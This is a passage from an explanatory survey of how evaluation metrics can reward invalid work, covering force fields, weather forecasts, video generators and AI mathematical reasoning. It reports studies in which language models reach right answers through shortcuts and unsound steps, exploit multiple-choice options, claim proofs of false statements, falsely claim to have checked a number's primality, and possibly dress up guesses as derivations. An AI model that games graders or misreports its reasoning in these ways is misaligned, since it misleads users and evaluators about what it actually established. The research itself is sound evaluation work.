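The metal simulations covered 27 transition metals at three temperatures, including the melting range. Each crystal was missing one atom, a type of defect absent from the training set, MPTrj. The seven molecules were considerably larger than any in SPICE-MACE-OFF, the training set for molecules. The time steps were 5 femtoseconds for metals and 1 for molecules, the same as earlier researchers had used with DFT. A model that stayed stable at these steps would therefore be about as smooth as the DFT calculation it replaces.

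| Version of eSEN | Force error, materials (meV/Å) | Conserves energy, metals | Force error, molecules (meV/Å) | Conserves energy, molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | yes | 6.36 | yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | no | 10.98 | no |
| At most 30 neighbours per atom | 44.11 | no | 6.52 | no |
| No smoothing at the cutoff | 44.69 | no | 6.33 | no |
| 512 distance functions instead of 10 | 48.29 | no | 5.40 | yes |
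| Different type of distance function | 44.83 | yes | 5.54 | yes |

On materials, the direct version has the lowest force error in the table, yet its simulations drift badly. Five of the six versions have force errors within 3% of one another, and three of those five fail the test. The energy error separates the standard and direct versions slightly better, at 17.02 and 18.66 meV per atom respectively. On molecules, the direct version's force error is much higher, so an evaluator would have had some warning without the simulations.

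The next two versions in the table show the effect of a rough energy surface. Both calculate forces as exact gradients of the energy. One considers only the 30 nearest neighbours of each atom, so its energy jumps when the 30th and 31st swap places, even if they move by a tiny distance. The other has no smoothing, so a neighbour's influence stops abruptly when it crosses the 6 Å cutoff. These jumps hardly alter the average error because few test structures lie exactly at one, but a long simulation crosses them repeatedly.

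The version with 512 distance functions fails on metals but passes on molecules. A model's pass therefore applies only to the kind of system it was tested on, and a developer would need to test it again on any other kind.

### Does accuracy predict more once a model has passed?

Fu, Wood and colleagues also claim that test error tracks physical properties more closely among models that conserve energy. If they are right, developers could save a lot of work by running the conservation test once and then using test error to choose among the models that passed. Test error is quick to calculate, while a property such as thermal conductivity takes time and specialist knowledge.

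They support the claim with plots of energy error against errors in thermal conductivity and crystal vibrations, first for published models and then for variants of eSEN. They describe the correlation among conserving models as strong but give no coefficient. Their results table allows a rough calculation, since it lists energy error on a crystal stability benchmark and thermal conductivity error for 11 models trained on the same data. They say three of these models, Orb, eqV2 and CHGNet, fail the conservation test. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two errors put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

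| Models included | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN, SevenNet, GRACE, MACE, M3GNet | 5 | 0.90 |
| These five and the three that fail | 8 | 0.36 |
| The five and MatRIS, DPA3 and AlphaNet | 8 | 0.33 |
| All 11 | 11 | 0.29 |

The first two rows fit the claim well, but MatRIS, DPA3 and AlphaNet have lower energy errors than SevenNet, GRACE and MACE and larger thermal conductivity errors. If the first three models conserve energy, passing the test made almost no difference to the correlation on this list. If they don't, the claim holds, but it rests on only five models. Two unrelated orderings of five models would have a correlation of 0.90 or more about one time in 24. The calculation is also only a rough check because its energy errors come from a different set of structures than those in the plots.

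The eSEN variants make a better-controlled comparison because they share a design and training data. For the same reason, they cannot show that the relation holds for other designs.

Excluding models that fail the conservation test is more informative than just removing outliers, which would tighten almost any plot, because the test doesn't use the models' property errors. There is also a plausible mechanism. Thermal conductivity depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy, so roughness in the energy that barely changes the forces can make the predicted conductivity badly wrong. Limiting the number of neighbours or removing the smoothing greatly affected thermal conductivity but had a fairly small effect on the other vibrational properties. A model that fails the test may therefore do badly at some tasks but not others.

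*MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark built at the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, supports part of this account. It measures how unfamiliar each structure in a simulation is compared with the training data. Direct-force models drifted more as structures became less familiar, and their simulations moved towards less familiar structures over time. Models that differentiate an energy showed little connection between unfamiliarity and drift. This is good evidence that conservation built into a model holds better on new structures than conservation learned from data. The comparison doesn't test whether accuracy predicts properties better among models that pass a physical check.

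Other results from *MLIP Arena* show that a model can do well on one physical check and poorly on another. One test places two atoms of the same element in empty space and varies the distance between them. At short distances, the energy should rise steadily as the atoms approach, so the rank correlation between energy and distance should be −1. MACE-MPA scored −0.997, but eSEN scored only −0.692, and its curves also contained sudden jumps in energy. Yet eSEN was among the best models in the benchmark's test of compressing and stretching whole crystals. *MLIP Arena* suggests that errors in the interactions between pairs of atoms cancel out in a crystal, where each atom has many neighbours.

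SevenNet had the largest mismatch between its forces and the slope of its energy on these two-atom curves, about 34 eV/Å, even though it calculates forces by differentiating its energy. The benchmark estimates the slope from energies at points 0.01 Å apart, so a jagged curve could produce such a mismatch. In a separate simulation of burning hydrogen, models' accuracy on crystals did not correlate with how well they reproduced the reaction. The properties in the eSEN study all concern crystals close to their resting state, so a developer interested in reactions would need a different check.

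### When a model can do without conservation

Many users of force fields never run a long simulation. In structure relaxation, the energy minimisation described earlier, the user wants only the final structure, so the path to it matters little. There is also no long run in which energy could build up.

The results of Fu, Wood and colleagues show how much this changes the comparison:

| Model | Forces | Finding stable crystals (F1, higher is better) | Distance of relaxed structures from DFT (lower is better) | Thermal conductivity error (lower is better) |
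|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | gradient | 0.831 | 0.0752 | 0.340 |
| eqV2 | direct | 0.815 | 0.0757 | 1.676 |
| SevenNet | gradient | 0.760 | 0.0847 | 0.550 |
| MACE | gradient | 0.669 | 0.0915 | 0.647 |

F1 combines the share of a model's "stable" predictions that are correct with the share of stable crystals that it finds. On the two tasks that depend on relaxation, eqV2 comes close to eSEN and clearly beats the other two models, but its error in thermal conductivity is by far the largest of the four. A gate that gave no credit to models that fail to conserve energy would have excluded eqV2, even though it is the second-best of the four at finding stable crystals.

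Dramko, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for a non-conservative model in *ADAPT*. Their model, also called ADAPT, predicts forces and energies with two separate networks, and they built it to relax silicon crystals with defects, such as a foreign atom in the lattice. They report a force error about 22% lower than that of a leading conservative design, with much less compute to train. In their workflow, the model brings the structure close to its resting state, then DFT completes the relaxation and can correct the small errors that remain, much as energy minimisation repaired some docked molecules. They state that they do not intend ADAPT for general molecular dynamics.

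Dramko and colleagues also had to deal with a different fault in the accuracy metric. Near the end of a relaxation, almost every force is close to zero, so a model that always predicted no movement would get a low error. They solved this without a physical check, by measuring force errors only on the starting structures, where many of the forces are substantial.

The vibrations of crystals are a borderline case. To calculate them, a program shifts atoms slightly and records how the forces change. Fu, Wood and colleagues found that eqV2's average error in vibrational entropy, a quantity that summarises all the vibrations, was 224 J/K/mol with shifts of 0.01 Å. With shifts of 0.2 Å, the error fell to 26 J/K/mol, about the same as for the conservative models GRACE and SevenNet, because larger shifts are less affected by the model's small-scale roughness. The individual vibrations were still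 wrong, but their errors mostly cancelled in the total. The researchers call the improvement deceptive, and it is for someone who needs the individual vibrations, but a chemist who needs only the entropy at room temperature could reasonably use the result.

Training with direct forces can also be a first step towards a conservative model. The same team trained eSEN with direct forces for 60 passes through the data, then removed the direct-force output and trained it for 40 more passes with forces computed from the gradient of the energy. The resulting model was more accurate than one trained conservatively for 100 passes, and training took 40% less time. The model would have failed a check for conservative forces after the first 60 passes, even though that stage led to a better conservative model.

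### Squared error and blurred weather forecasts

Weather forecasting raises a similar problem, because developers commonly train and score models by squared error. Suppose that 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring districts, and that each is equally likely. A forecaster who picks one district is exactly right half the time. When she is wrong, she is 20 mm out in both districts, a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, so her average is 400. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm in each district makes a forecast that cannot come true, but he scores better because his squared error is always 10² + 10² = 200.

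This follows from the scoring rule, whatever method the forecaster uses. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, and averaging flattens sharp features such as fronts and storm centres.

Some physical checks would miss the blurring. Total rainfall is 20 mm in both possible outcomes and in the blurred forecast, so the forecast would pass a test for conservation of water. Averaging preserves any quantity that is a simple sum, but not one that involves squares. If the wind will blow at 10 metres per second from either the east or the west, the average forecast has no wind and therefore no kinetic energy. A check on kinetic energy or peak rainfall would detect the blurring.

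The blurred forecast's usefulness again depends on who uses it. An insurer may want the expected rainfall for each district, which the forecast correctly gives as ten millimetres, but an engineer modelling a flood needs a rainfall pattern that could actually occur. A developer can serve both with an ensemble, a set of separate, sharp forecasts whose average has a low squared error.

### Generated video

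Many different videos could fit the same instruction, so evaluators usually can't compare a generated video with a single right answer. Instead, they measure its visual quality and how well it follows the instruction. Some developers now call video generators "world models" and use them to train robots or help robots choose actions. For these uses, it matters whether objects and bodies move as they would in reality.

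*HumanScore* (2026) tests 13 generators on videos of a single person performing one of 51 types of movement. Software estimates the person's three-dimensional pose in each frame, and six checks look for physical faults. The researchers compared the results with three visual-quality scores from VBench, a widely used video benchmark:

| Group of checks | What they detect | Rank correlation with visual quality |
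|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | extra limbs, bones that change length | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Pose | impossible joint angles, body parts passing through each other | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Movement over time | impossible speeds and accelerations | 0.19 to 0.35 |

Ranking the generators by the pose checks gives almost the same order as ranking them by visual quality, so these checks add little to a ranking, although they can still identify a bad video. The movement checks add much more. OpenAI's Sora-2 scored 90.8 out of 100 for anatomy and 73.5 for movement, while PixVerse 5.5 scored 86.9 and 97.2. With only 13 generators, correlations in the low range of 0.19 to 0.35 are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

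A low correlation could also mean that the checks on movement are mostly noise, but two results suggest otherwise. Real videos scored 98.2 for movement, and people who compared pairs of generated videos ranked the generators in nearly the same order as the checks did. Noise is a bigger concern for some other checks. Real videos scored 92.0 for constant bone length, while one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, scored 94.9. Real people's bones do not change length, so at least part of the real videos' shortfall must come from the software that estimates the pose. Overall, real videos scored 96.2 and the best generator scored 92.6, a gap not much larger than errors of this size.

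*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) checks whole scenes using camera geometry. An object of height H at distance Z has height h = fH/Z in the picture, where f is the camera's focal length. For a rigid object seen through a fixed lens, h × Z must therefore stay constant. If a train moves from 10 to 20 metres away and its image shrinks only from 100 pixels to 75, h × Z rises from 1,000 to 1,500, so the train has in effect grown by half. Two further checks test whether the object moves smoothly and whether the distances between points on it stay fixed.

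They applied the checks to 168 videos from six generators and 15 real ones, and argue that common measures of visual quality cannot detect these faults because they compare pixels or general content. The argument is convincing for a train but weaker for the videos of people and animals in the same collection, because a person who crouches really does get shorter. The distance Z is also estimated from the video itself. An object that doubles in size can look like one that has moved to half the distance. If the software halves its estimate of Z as a result, h × Z stays constant and the check misses the fault.

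*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 video generators on 300 robot tasks. A model judge marked each video as passing or failing on six physical criteria and on whether it followed the instruction. LTX-2.5 Distilled followed the instruction in 89% of its videos, slightly more than HunyuanVideo 1.5 at 87%. But objects appeared, vanished or changed identity without explanation in 57% of LTX's videos, compared with 27% of HunyuanVideo's. A robot trained on such videos could learn that a cup disappears when the robot reaches for it.

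The headline score in *WorldPhy* is compensatory because it is the sum of seven pass rates. Kling 3.0 came first with 6.60 out of 7, an average of 94%. By the same counting argument as for two properties, at least 60% of its videos pass all seven criteria. The share cannot exceed 85%, the pass rate on its worst criterion, but the published averages are not enough to determine where in that range it falls.

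All 13 generators scored lowest on contact (whether objects move only when something touches them) and on support and motion (whether they fall, rest and collide believably). These are also two of the three criteria on which the judge was least reliable. In a test on videos rated by people, its ratings matched theirs 69.5% of the time for contact and 65.8% for support and motion, compared with 79.3% for the robot's joints. Contact and motion may well be hardest for the generators, but the judge's errors could also account for part of the difference in scores.

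## How often do correct answers rest on invalid reasoning?

Most mathematics and science questions have a single right answer, so evaluators ask the model for a number, a formula or a name and compare it with an answer key. A program can grade thousands of answers this way at almost no cost. Grading the reasoning takes someone who can follow it, and few people can do that for olympiad or research problems.

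Checking a model's response against an answer key shows only whether the final answer is right. The model may have derived that answer, remembered it, guessed it from a few small cases, or made two mistakes that cancelled out. Guessing from small cases is risky because a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that tries ten values and concludes that the pattern always holds would be wrong here, but the same method earns full marks on any question where the pattern does continue.

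### Graded olympiad proofs

Evaluators can avoid the problem by asking for a proof and grading all of it. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) did this with the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, and graders with olympiad experience marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points per run. At the time, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number, but on the USAMO the best of 11 models averaged 12.6 points. Seven of the models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

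The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They often generalised from small cases or called a crucial step trivial. Petrov and colleagues trace the models' habit of putting a final answer in a box to training that rewards final answers, which a program finds by looking for the box. On a problem that asked for every number with a certain property, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, but boxed only the number 2.

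Models have improved a lot since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, after humans reviewed the grades. In July 2026, the technology companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of the 42 points, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). An investor also announced perfect scores for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents graded those, while the IMO's organisers graded Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's entries.

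A model that can write excellent proofs may still write invalid proofs of false statements. MathArena tests this with BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made by altering results from recent research papers. The evaluators ask the model to prove each statement, and the model passes if it says the statement is false or says it cannot prove the statement.

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements handled correctly |
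|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Asking a model to prove false statements tests its reasoning without anyone having to read the proofs. A valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion, so any claimed proof of a false statement must contain an error. GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% for its olympiad proofs but claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. This shows that a confident proof is weak evidence when the user doesn't already know whether the statement is true. The figures don't show how often models reason badly about true statements, because asking for a proof of a false statement pushes the model towards a bad proof.

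Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on proofs. The two scores come from different problems, though, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its proof competitions are too small to rank models reliably. To measure how often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning, evaluators need to grade the final answer and the reasoning in the same solution.

### Right answers with flawed solutions

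Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, checked the reasoning in models' solutions using a dataset called MathOlympiadEval. It includes 146 competition problems with definite answers, along with solutions by two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students judged whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, and different people reviewed each judgement in three rounds.

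| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Online collection of school olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but the graders found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. About half of the correct answers therefore came with a flawed solution. The grading standard is strict, because a single unjustified step makes a whole solution unsound even if a reader could easily fill the gap.

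These figures also show how logical validity differs from physical validity. With 80.1% accuracy and 39.7% validity, the bounds given earlier allow a gated score between 19.8% and 39.7%. The actual score is 39.7%, the highest possible, because every valid solution had the right answer. This is expected because a complete, valid derivation from the stated problem can only end in the right answer, whereas a docked molecule can have perfect bonds and sit in the wrong place. If graders could judge reasoning perfectly, they would not need the answer key. In practice they make mistakes, and the key is an easy way to catch some of them.

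*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines what goes wrong in such solutions. Its researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers only. They then had people inspect 680 of its solutions and sort those with a right answer and flawed reasoning into six types:

| Type of flaw | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
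| Numerical coincidence | an invalid cancellation that gives the right fraction | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | testing three cases and claiming a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | the right expression appears after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

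Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. A student who forgets to rule out x = 0 has usually understood the problem and could fix the solution in one line. A solution that relies on a miracle step can't be fixed that way, because it contains no argument for the answer.

The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memory. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the miracle-step solutions and 63% of the other flawed solutions. The difference fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because easy answers would also be easier to remember and to guess.

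The study also shows how repeated attempts inflate a score. Pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N attempts has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires sound reasoning in that attempt. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, the model scored 26.7% on Verified Pass@N and 31.2 points higher, about 58%, on Pass@N. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed 1,024 times at random, with repeats allowed, would hit the right answer about 64% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). With this many attempts, Pass@N hardly distinguishes solving from guessing.

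Rewarding the reasoning during training raised Verified Pass@1024 to 62.6% and made miracle steps 71% less common. The reward was a second model's score for each solution against a list of requirements for that problem. A model judge did the verifying in both cases, so the exact percentages depend on its accuracy.

Larger models made similar mistakes, though less often. The researchers chose 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the questions were chosen.

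### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, ask a different question, which is whether the model used the ability that the problem was meant to test. They call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces that ability with a shortcut that experts would not accept. They apply three criteria:

1. The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
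2. The shortcut bypasses the intended ability. A method that merely differs from the reference solution doesn't count.
3. The reasoning does not independently establish the answer. It shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped without calculating the percentage for any other candidate. In a similar problem about another metal, the model first derived an equation that the unknown salt had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Both solutions tested candidates, but Ren and colleagues count only the first as a hack.

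The study covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from olympiad-style sources and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very difficult questions. A panel of three model judges marked each solution as hacked or clean. The panel missed about two in five of the hacks that human experts had identified. Derivation-adjusted accuracy is a gated score, the share of all solutions that are both correct and clean.

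| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 30.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
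| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads on accuracy, but Kimi-K3 leads on the adjusted score and Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from fifth place to second. With roughly 320 solutions per model, GPT-5.5's lead of 1.2 points is about four problems, and Kimi-K3's lead of 3.7 points is about 12. Neither lead settles which model is better. Gemini also had an advantage because its solutions counted as hacked only if two out of two judges agreed, while two votes out of three were enough for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3. Gemini had only two judges because no judge graded its own model's work.

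Hacking became more common as problems became harder. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on HLE. But these percentages include solutions with wrong answers, which the study's definition of a solution hack excludes. Part of the rise therefore comes from models that took a shortcut when they were stuck and still got the answer wrong. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks produced the right answer. The study also tested only strong models on the textbook problems. Among the strongest current version of each model family, the rise was smaller, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

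The rate depended on the type of answer as well as the difficulty. It was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to search for and check than a symbolic formula. They also conjecture that training is partly responsible, because a model rewarded for correct final answers does better by guessing than by giving up. Newer models mostly hack less, but there are exceptions. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 43.2% and then 20.4% in the next two versions, but rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

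### What stricter instructions removed

If shortcuts inflate the score, telling models not to use them should lower it. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 1,008 solutions for each set of instructions. All four stricter sets of instructions allowed the model to say it could not solve the problem rigorously.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
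|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Show that the answer is the only one possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Derive the answer, but search if that is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name a method first, then label each step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The first three stricter versions removed some hacked answers but left the number of clean solutions about the same. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score never reflected real ability, because models that could have derived those answers should have produced more clean solutions once the shortcut was blocked.

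The strictest version supports this less clearly. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 were hacked answers and 3.4 were clean ones, so about 40% of the loss came from clean answers that models replaced with abstentions or wrong answers. In physics, where few correct answers had been hacked, the share of clean, correct solutions fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 lost a fifth of its clean solutions across all subjects, while Gemini lost almost none. A low score under strict instructions can therefore mean that a model is too cautious.

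The fall in hacking may also partly reflect better-disguised guesses. The judges see only the written solution, so a model told that its method will be graded can write up a guess to look like a derivation. Letting the model abstain gives it an honest alternative but doesn't prevent this.

### Is a successful search invalid reasoning?

The main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model calculated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues say this meets all three of their criteria for a hack. On the third, they argue that the search shows only that a candidate matches the product.

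But matching the product is all that the problem requires. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, apart from the order, so no other six primes can multiply to the given number, and the search has proved the answer. The search range was also sensible, because the sixth root of the product must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes, and only five runs of six consecutive primes span any such point. A strict examiner might want the model to mention these facts, but if the model really did the arithmetic, the answer is as secure as any derivation could make it.

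A reader can trust the six primes because anyone can redo the multiplication. In another solution, a model claimed to have confirmed by exhaustive checking that a number was prime. The judge believed the claim, but a human expert found that the number equals 23² × 1,867.

The example therefore fails the third criterion, although it may meet the first two if the problem was meant to test number theory. The third criterion concerns logical validity, and the first two concern construct validity. These can come apart in both directions:

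| | Intended ability used | Intended ability bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning establishes the answer | a complete derivation | the six primes |
| Reasoning does not establish it | a derivation with a faulty step | the thallium salt |

Derivation-adjusted accuracy removes credit from every answer in the right-hand column, including those whose logic holds. It can also give credit to faulty derivations. When Ren and colleagues ran a separate checker for step errors on correct solutions, it found errors in 53.0% of the clean ones and none in 14.7% of the hacked ones. This supports their claim that hacking differs from faulty reasoning, but it also means that the 38.0% for GPT-5.5 can't be read as the share of problems it solved with valid reasoning. Separate labels for whether the argument holds and whether it uses the intended method would let readers calculate either figure.

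It can be reasonable for a benchmark to exclude a logically valid method. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models often turned geometry problems into algebra by introducing coordinates. The resulting proofs can be valid, but they provide little evidence of geometric reasoning, which the benchmark was supposed to test, so the researchers told the models in advance not to use coordinates. Ren and colleagues' standard instructions asked only for step-by-step reasoning, so a model that searched for the six primes did not break any rule it had been given.

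Judging the method also risks penalising originality. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) scores solutions against a short list of steps that experts consider essential. Its formula deducts points when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference, and deducts more for having fewer. An elegant proof that needs half the usual steps would therefore lose marks.

### Exploiting multiple-choice options

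Multiple-choice questions give a model another way to answer correctly without solving the problem. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 language models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

Some of this gain is ordinary guessing, which the researchers remove. Let A be the model's accuracy without options, B its accuracy with them, and k the number of options. A model that guesses whenever it can't solve the question should score A + (1 − A)/k, so they define exploitation as

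E = B − [A + (1 − A)/k].

Suppose a model scores 60% without options and 90% with four options. Guessing would raise its score from 60% to 70%, so the other 20 points must come from information in the options.

Models can put each answer option into an equation to see which one works, or rule out options that have the wrong sign or size. Sometimes they don't need the question. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw only the options. Of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, only about 23% were explained by the model working out an answer and then picking the closest option.

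Elimination is valid reasoning, because if exactly one of four options is correct and three are impossible, the fourth must be correct. Ren and colleagues also accept eliminating explicit options as legitimate. But the argument depends on knowing that one of the listed options is correct, and users rarely supply such a list. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with chatbots in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A high score may therefore be a valid measure of how well a model chooses among options but a poor measure of how well it answers questions without them.

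Raman and colleagues removed this premise by replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct, which was true in one question out of k. Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they first reasoned without options and then saw the altered list. Making the wrong options harder was a less reliable remedy. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and harder wrong answers than its predecessor, MMLU, but models could still beat chance on it from the options alone, and two of them exploited it more than MMLU. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the version of the study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor indication of the mistake it made.

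The researchers recommend having the model reason before it sees any options, and reporting its reasoning and its selection separately. This works less well for models that always reason before answering, because they can reason again once the options appear.

### When is a correct answer enough?

For many uses, people don't need the derivation because they can check the answer directly. An engineer can substitute a proposed root into the equation, and a mathematician can verify a counterexample even if the model found it by luck. Denying credit for these answers because of how the model reached them would understate how useful the model is.

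Other answers can't be checked this way. One problem in the solution-hacking study asks for the longest possible tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as well known, tested it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and gave the resulting value. A user could confirm that a particular tour has this length, but not that no other tour is longer. The same applies to most claims that something is a maximum, holds in all cases, or doesn't exist. The benchmark's grader can accept such an answer because it matches the key, but a user with a new problem has no key and must take the model's word for it unless the model gives a sound argument.

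A model's record of correct answers is also evidence, which is a strong argument for final-answer scoring when new questions resemble those in the test. If a model answers 95% of fresh questions correctly, a user has good reason to trust its next answer even when the written reasoning is poor. The written solution may not be how the model found the answer. Petrov and colleagues, for instance, graded only the final write-up, not the longer working that came before it. The argument is weaker when the new question differs, because a remembered answer is useless on an unfamiliar problem and a pattern that held in the test may fail outside it. The record is also weak evidence if the test questions had short answers that were easy to search for and the user's questions do not.

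None of this helps when the user wants the argument itself. When a mathematician asks for a proof of a conjecture, there is no separate answer to compare with a key, so a person or a computer has to check the reasoning. Human experts can check proofs for six olympiad problems a year, but they can hardly check every proof that a model can now produce. This is one reason researchers ask models to write proofs that a computer can check.

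## What does a formal proof checker guarantee?

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. A theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In words, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The round brackets contain the assumptions, including h, a proof that P and Q both hold. The statement to prove follows the colon, and the proof term follows `:=`. Here h.2 is the half of h that proves Q, h.1 is the half that proves P, and the angle brackets pair them.

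Lean treats a statement as a type, like the type for whole numbers in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking types. For example, if a proof of "Q and P" gave its two halves in the wrong order, Lean would reject it because the first half would be a proof of P where the statement needs a proof of Q.

A small program called the kernel makes the final check. Proof terms for substantial theorems are too long to write by hand, so mathematicians and language models write short commands, called tactics, that construct the term. A bug in a tactic does not cause the kernel to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces.

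A formal proof checker is the strictest test of logical validity available. People who grade olympiad proofs have to decide whether an unexplained step is obvious or a gap, but the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this property to score models on open conjectures. It states each conjecture in Lean and credits a model only for a formal proof of the conjecture or its negation, so it needs no answer key.

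### What formal proof costs

A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can use the theorem only if someone has formalised it. An OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, mainly because it had to derive one deep result from first principles. A benchmark that accepts only Lean proofs partly measures skill at formalisation, because it would give no credit to a model that found the 18-page argument but could not formalise it.

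The time needed to formalise a proof is falling quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result the company announced in September 2026. In November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do the same work in 30 hours. Formalising a proof can also be quicker than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalisation and verification took another 17.

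### Placeholders and extra axioms

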